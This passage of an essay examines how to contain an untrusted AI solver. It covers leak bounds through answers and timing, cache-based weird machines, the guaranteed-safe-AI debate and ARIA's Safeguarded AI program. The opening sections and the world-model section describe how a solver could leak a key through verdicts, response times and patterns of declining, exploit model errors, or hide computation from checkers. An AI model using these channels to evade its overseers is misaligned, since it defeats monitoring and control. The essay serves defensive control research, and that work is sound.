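A solver that knew a 256-bit key could reveal it in 256 queries through its verdicts alone, and in 60 if it could also choose among ten response times. Erasing the solver's memory between queries would not necessarily prevent this, since the solver might be able to tell from a question's wording or position in a series which part of the key to send next.

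Operators can lower the limit by not tolerating unusual behavior. Suppose every response takes the same time, answers are unique, and the operators shut the solver down if it declines more than 100 of 1,000 questions that it should be able to answer. The solver can then produce at most 2⁴⁶⁹ patterns of answering and declining without being shut down, so it can convey at most 469 bits instead of 1,000.

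These figures are upper limits, and noise would reduce how much gets through. They measure information rather than harm, and a single bit can do damage if someone has arranged to act on it. Even the unique correct answer to a badly chosen question can be dangerous. The commenter on Ammann's post also observed that nobody knows how many bits from a hostile system a person can safely receive, and that a thousand bits in a minute may be worse than a thousand over a year.

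### Hidden state that computes

Hidden state can perform computations as well as leak information. A weird machine is a system's unintended behavior used as a computer. *Computing with Time* (Evtyushkin, Benjamin et al., 2021) introduced weird machines that run in a processor's microarchitecture.

In principle, the presence of a line in the cache can represent a 1 and its absence a 0. Suppose a processor runs some transient instructions, which it will soon cancel, that read two such lines and then load a third. If both lines are in the cache, the reads finish quickly and the third line is loaded before the cancellation. If either line is missing, the processor cancels the instructions first. The third line therefore ends up in the cache only if both inputs were 1, so the sequence computes a logical AND without leaving a trace in the registers.

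Evtyushkin and colleagues used their weird machines to conceal how malware decrypts and starts its hidden part. Such machines are still difficult to build. Ping-Lun Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bending microarchitectural weird machines towards practicality* that people had to build the earlier ones by hand, which kept their use very limited. In slides for a May 2026 talk, *Transient Architectural Execution*, several of the same researchers still called existing weird machines "very limited".

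A checker that inspects every register and memory value could thus miss part of what a program computes. The result still has to leave the hidden state, for example through a timed read, before it can affect anything else, so a limit on the solver's outputs also applies to hidden computations. Security researchers built these machines deliberately, so their existence is no evidence that a search for fast or correct programs would produce one by accident.

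### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a more general way to limit what a powerful AI system can do. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or establishes an upper bound on the probability that it does not. The specification may include hyperproperties, so it can require secrecy as well as correct behavior.

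By their definition, the world model should cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification, and overestimate these effects where feasible. If the specification demands secrecy, a leak through clock frequency is relevant even if the modelers don't know about the Hertzbleed attack. To meet the requirement, they would therefore have to solve the problem of listing every channel.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. As a simple example, suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps. If a system provably meets its specification in the model, it meets it in reality with a probability of at least

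```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

Over 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

Optimization makes ε hard to estimate. Engineers might compare the model's predictions with what happens after typical actions and find one error in a million. But a solver that benefits from such errors may look for the one action that the model gets wrong and repeat it at every step, so ε is useful only if it holds for the actions the solver would choose. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) reports that researchers can already learn world models with measurable error, and it envisions agents that detect and correct deviations as they act. If that error is measured on ordinary behavior, it may not hold for the actions such a solver would choose.

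In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects, much as Fetzer did, that proofs cannot guarantee outcomes in the physical world. When engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, they could guarantee the absence of certain software bugs, but not a successful landing or a working transistor. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk. Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a physical machine matches the one in the proof and has no manufacturing defects or secret backdoors.

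He considers most serious AI threats too complex to model. He argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees is enough to prove that it will not reach 60. For the virus, she proposes checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but would not require simulating a body. She suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to show that a proof belongs to a particular machine. She also points out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are explicit.

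Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, called the proposal "vaporware" in a comment on Ammann's post and dismissed the idea that useful overestimates of this kind are feasible. He approved of runtime monitoring, but said it would be useless to anyone who believed in the guarantee. That last point is too strong, because a guarantee that depends on assumptions is a good reason to monitor those assumptions. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supported using AI to develop verified software but said this could not replace work on AI safety.

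How well overestimating works depends on the requirement. Consider a model in which the only constraint on response time is that it falls between 0 and 40 milliseconds. If that range is correct, it guarantees that nobody waits longer than 40 milliseconds, but not that the response time is independent of a secret, because the model allows any dependence within the range. The range still limits the leak: if an observer can distinguish only ten response times within it, the timing of each response reveals at most about 3.3 bits. Proving such a limit is easier than proving that nothing leaks, though it requires an assumption about the observer's clock and does not cover leaks through power consumption.

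Ammann limits the approach to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Caches, frequency scaling and Rowhammer involve no new physics, so a system within this limit might still exploit them. A world model would have to cover them wherever they could affect whether the safety specification is met.

### The British program in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI program. The program originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that it would stop investing in specialized AI systems, because general models were improving faster than expected, and would expand its tools for mathematical modeling and proof. Dalrymple directed the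 program and later became its technical advisor.

His successor, Ammann, judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before in the revised program thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. The program moved £18 million from AI model training to the tools and made cybersecurity its initial focus. Its possible applications include verified microarchitectures and checks of RTL designs against their specifications. The program is due to end in late 2027. ARIA opened another call for proposals on 4 September 2026, with decisions due on 30 November.

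In the 2025 announcement, Dalrymple said that a proof checker gives AI systems feedback that is much harder to exploit than feedback from tests, because a proof has to cover every case. A proof checker would have rejected the GPU kernel that returned its inputs unchanged, since no valid proof could cover negative numbers. Unless the specification restricts timing, though, it would still accept the authentication-tag check that exits early.

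The program's new focus is closer to problems researchers have already partly solved, such as verifying small processors. It also postpones the question of whether anyone can build adequate world models for more open settings, so the program's results so far do not settle the dispute with its critics.

### Designing a solver's task

Developers can avoid rewarding physical effects by calculating the score inside the model. They might count a program's instructions, or simulate how long it takes, without running it on the target machine. If the model predicts speed badly, the resulting programs will be slower, which is why CryptOpt times its programs on real processors. The solver may also find programs that are fast only in the simulation.

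Developers will usually discover such errors when they test the finished program on a real machine. If they reject it and start another search, their decision provides physical feedback. Kumar and Garrabrant describe the same problem with human audits, where repeated rejection and debugging favors designs that fool the auditors. They expect this pressure to be weaker than pressure within the search. A developer who runs 20 searches and keeps the program that performs best on the real machine applies about 4.3 bits of selection, while Thompson's search used feedback from the chip in every generation.

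Fixed answer formats and response times limit what the solver can convey, even if the score rewards the wrong thing. A format can require one standard version of each answer, such as sorted factors or a program with its instructions in a prescribed order. The operator can also hold every answer until a deadline, as the experimental seL4 kernel does when it switches domains, and treat a late answer as a refusal. Every question then takes as long as the hardest one the operator is willing to wait for. Neither measure hides power consumption or changes in a shared cache, so the solver also needs a separate machine if other programs could observe these.

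Rechecking an answer on different hardware exposes solutions that depend on one device. This is easy for proofs, because checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding it. The second machine should receive only the answer and should not have taken part in the search, because a solver that received scores from both machines could adapt to both.

The choice of hardware for rechecking also matters. In 2018, rechecking on an AMD processor would probably have exposed a program that relied on Meltdown on an Intel processor, but could have missed one that relied on Spectre. Rechecking outputs would not reveal the tag check's timing leak on any processor, so developers have to explicitly prohibit secret-dependent timing or use a search that cannot produce it.
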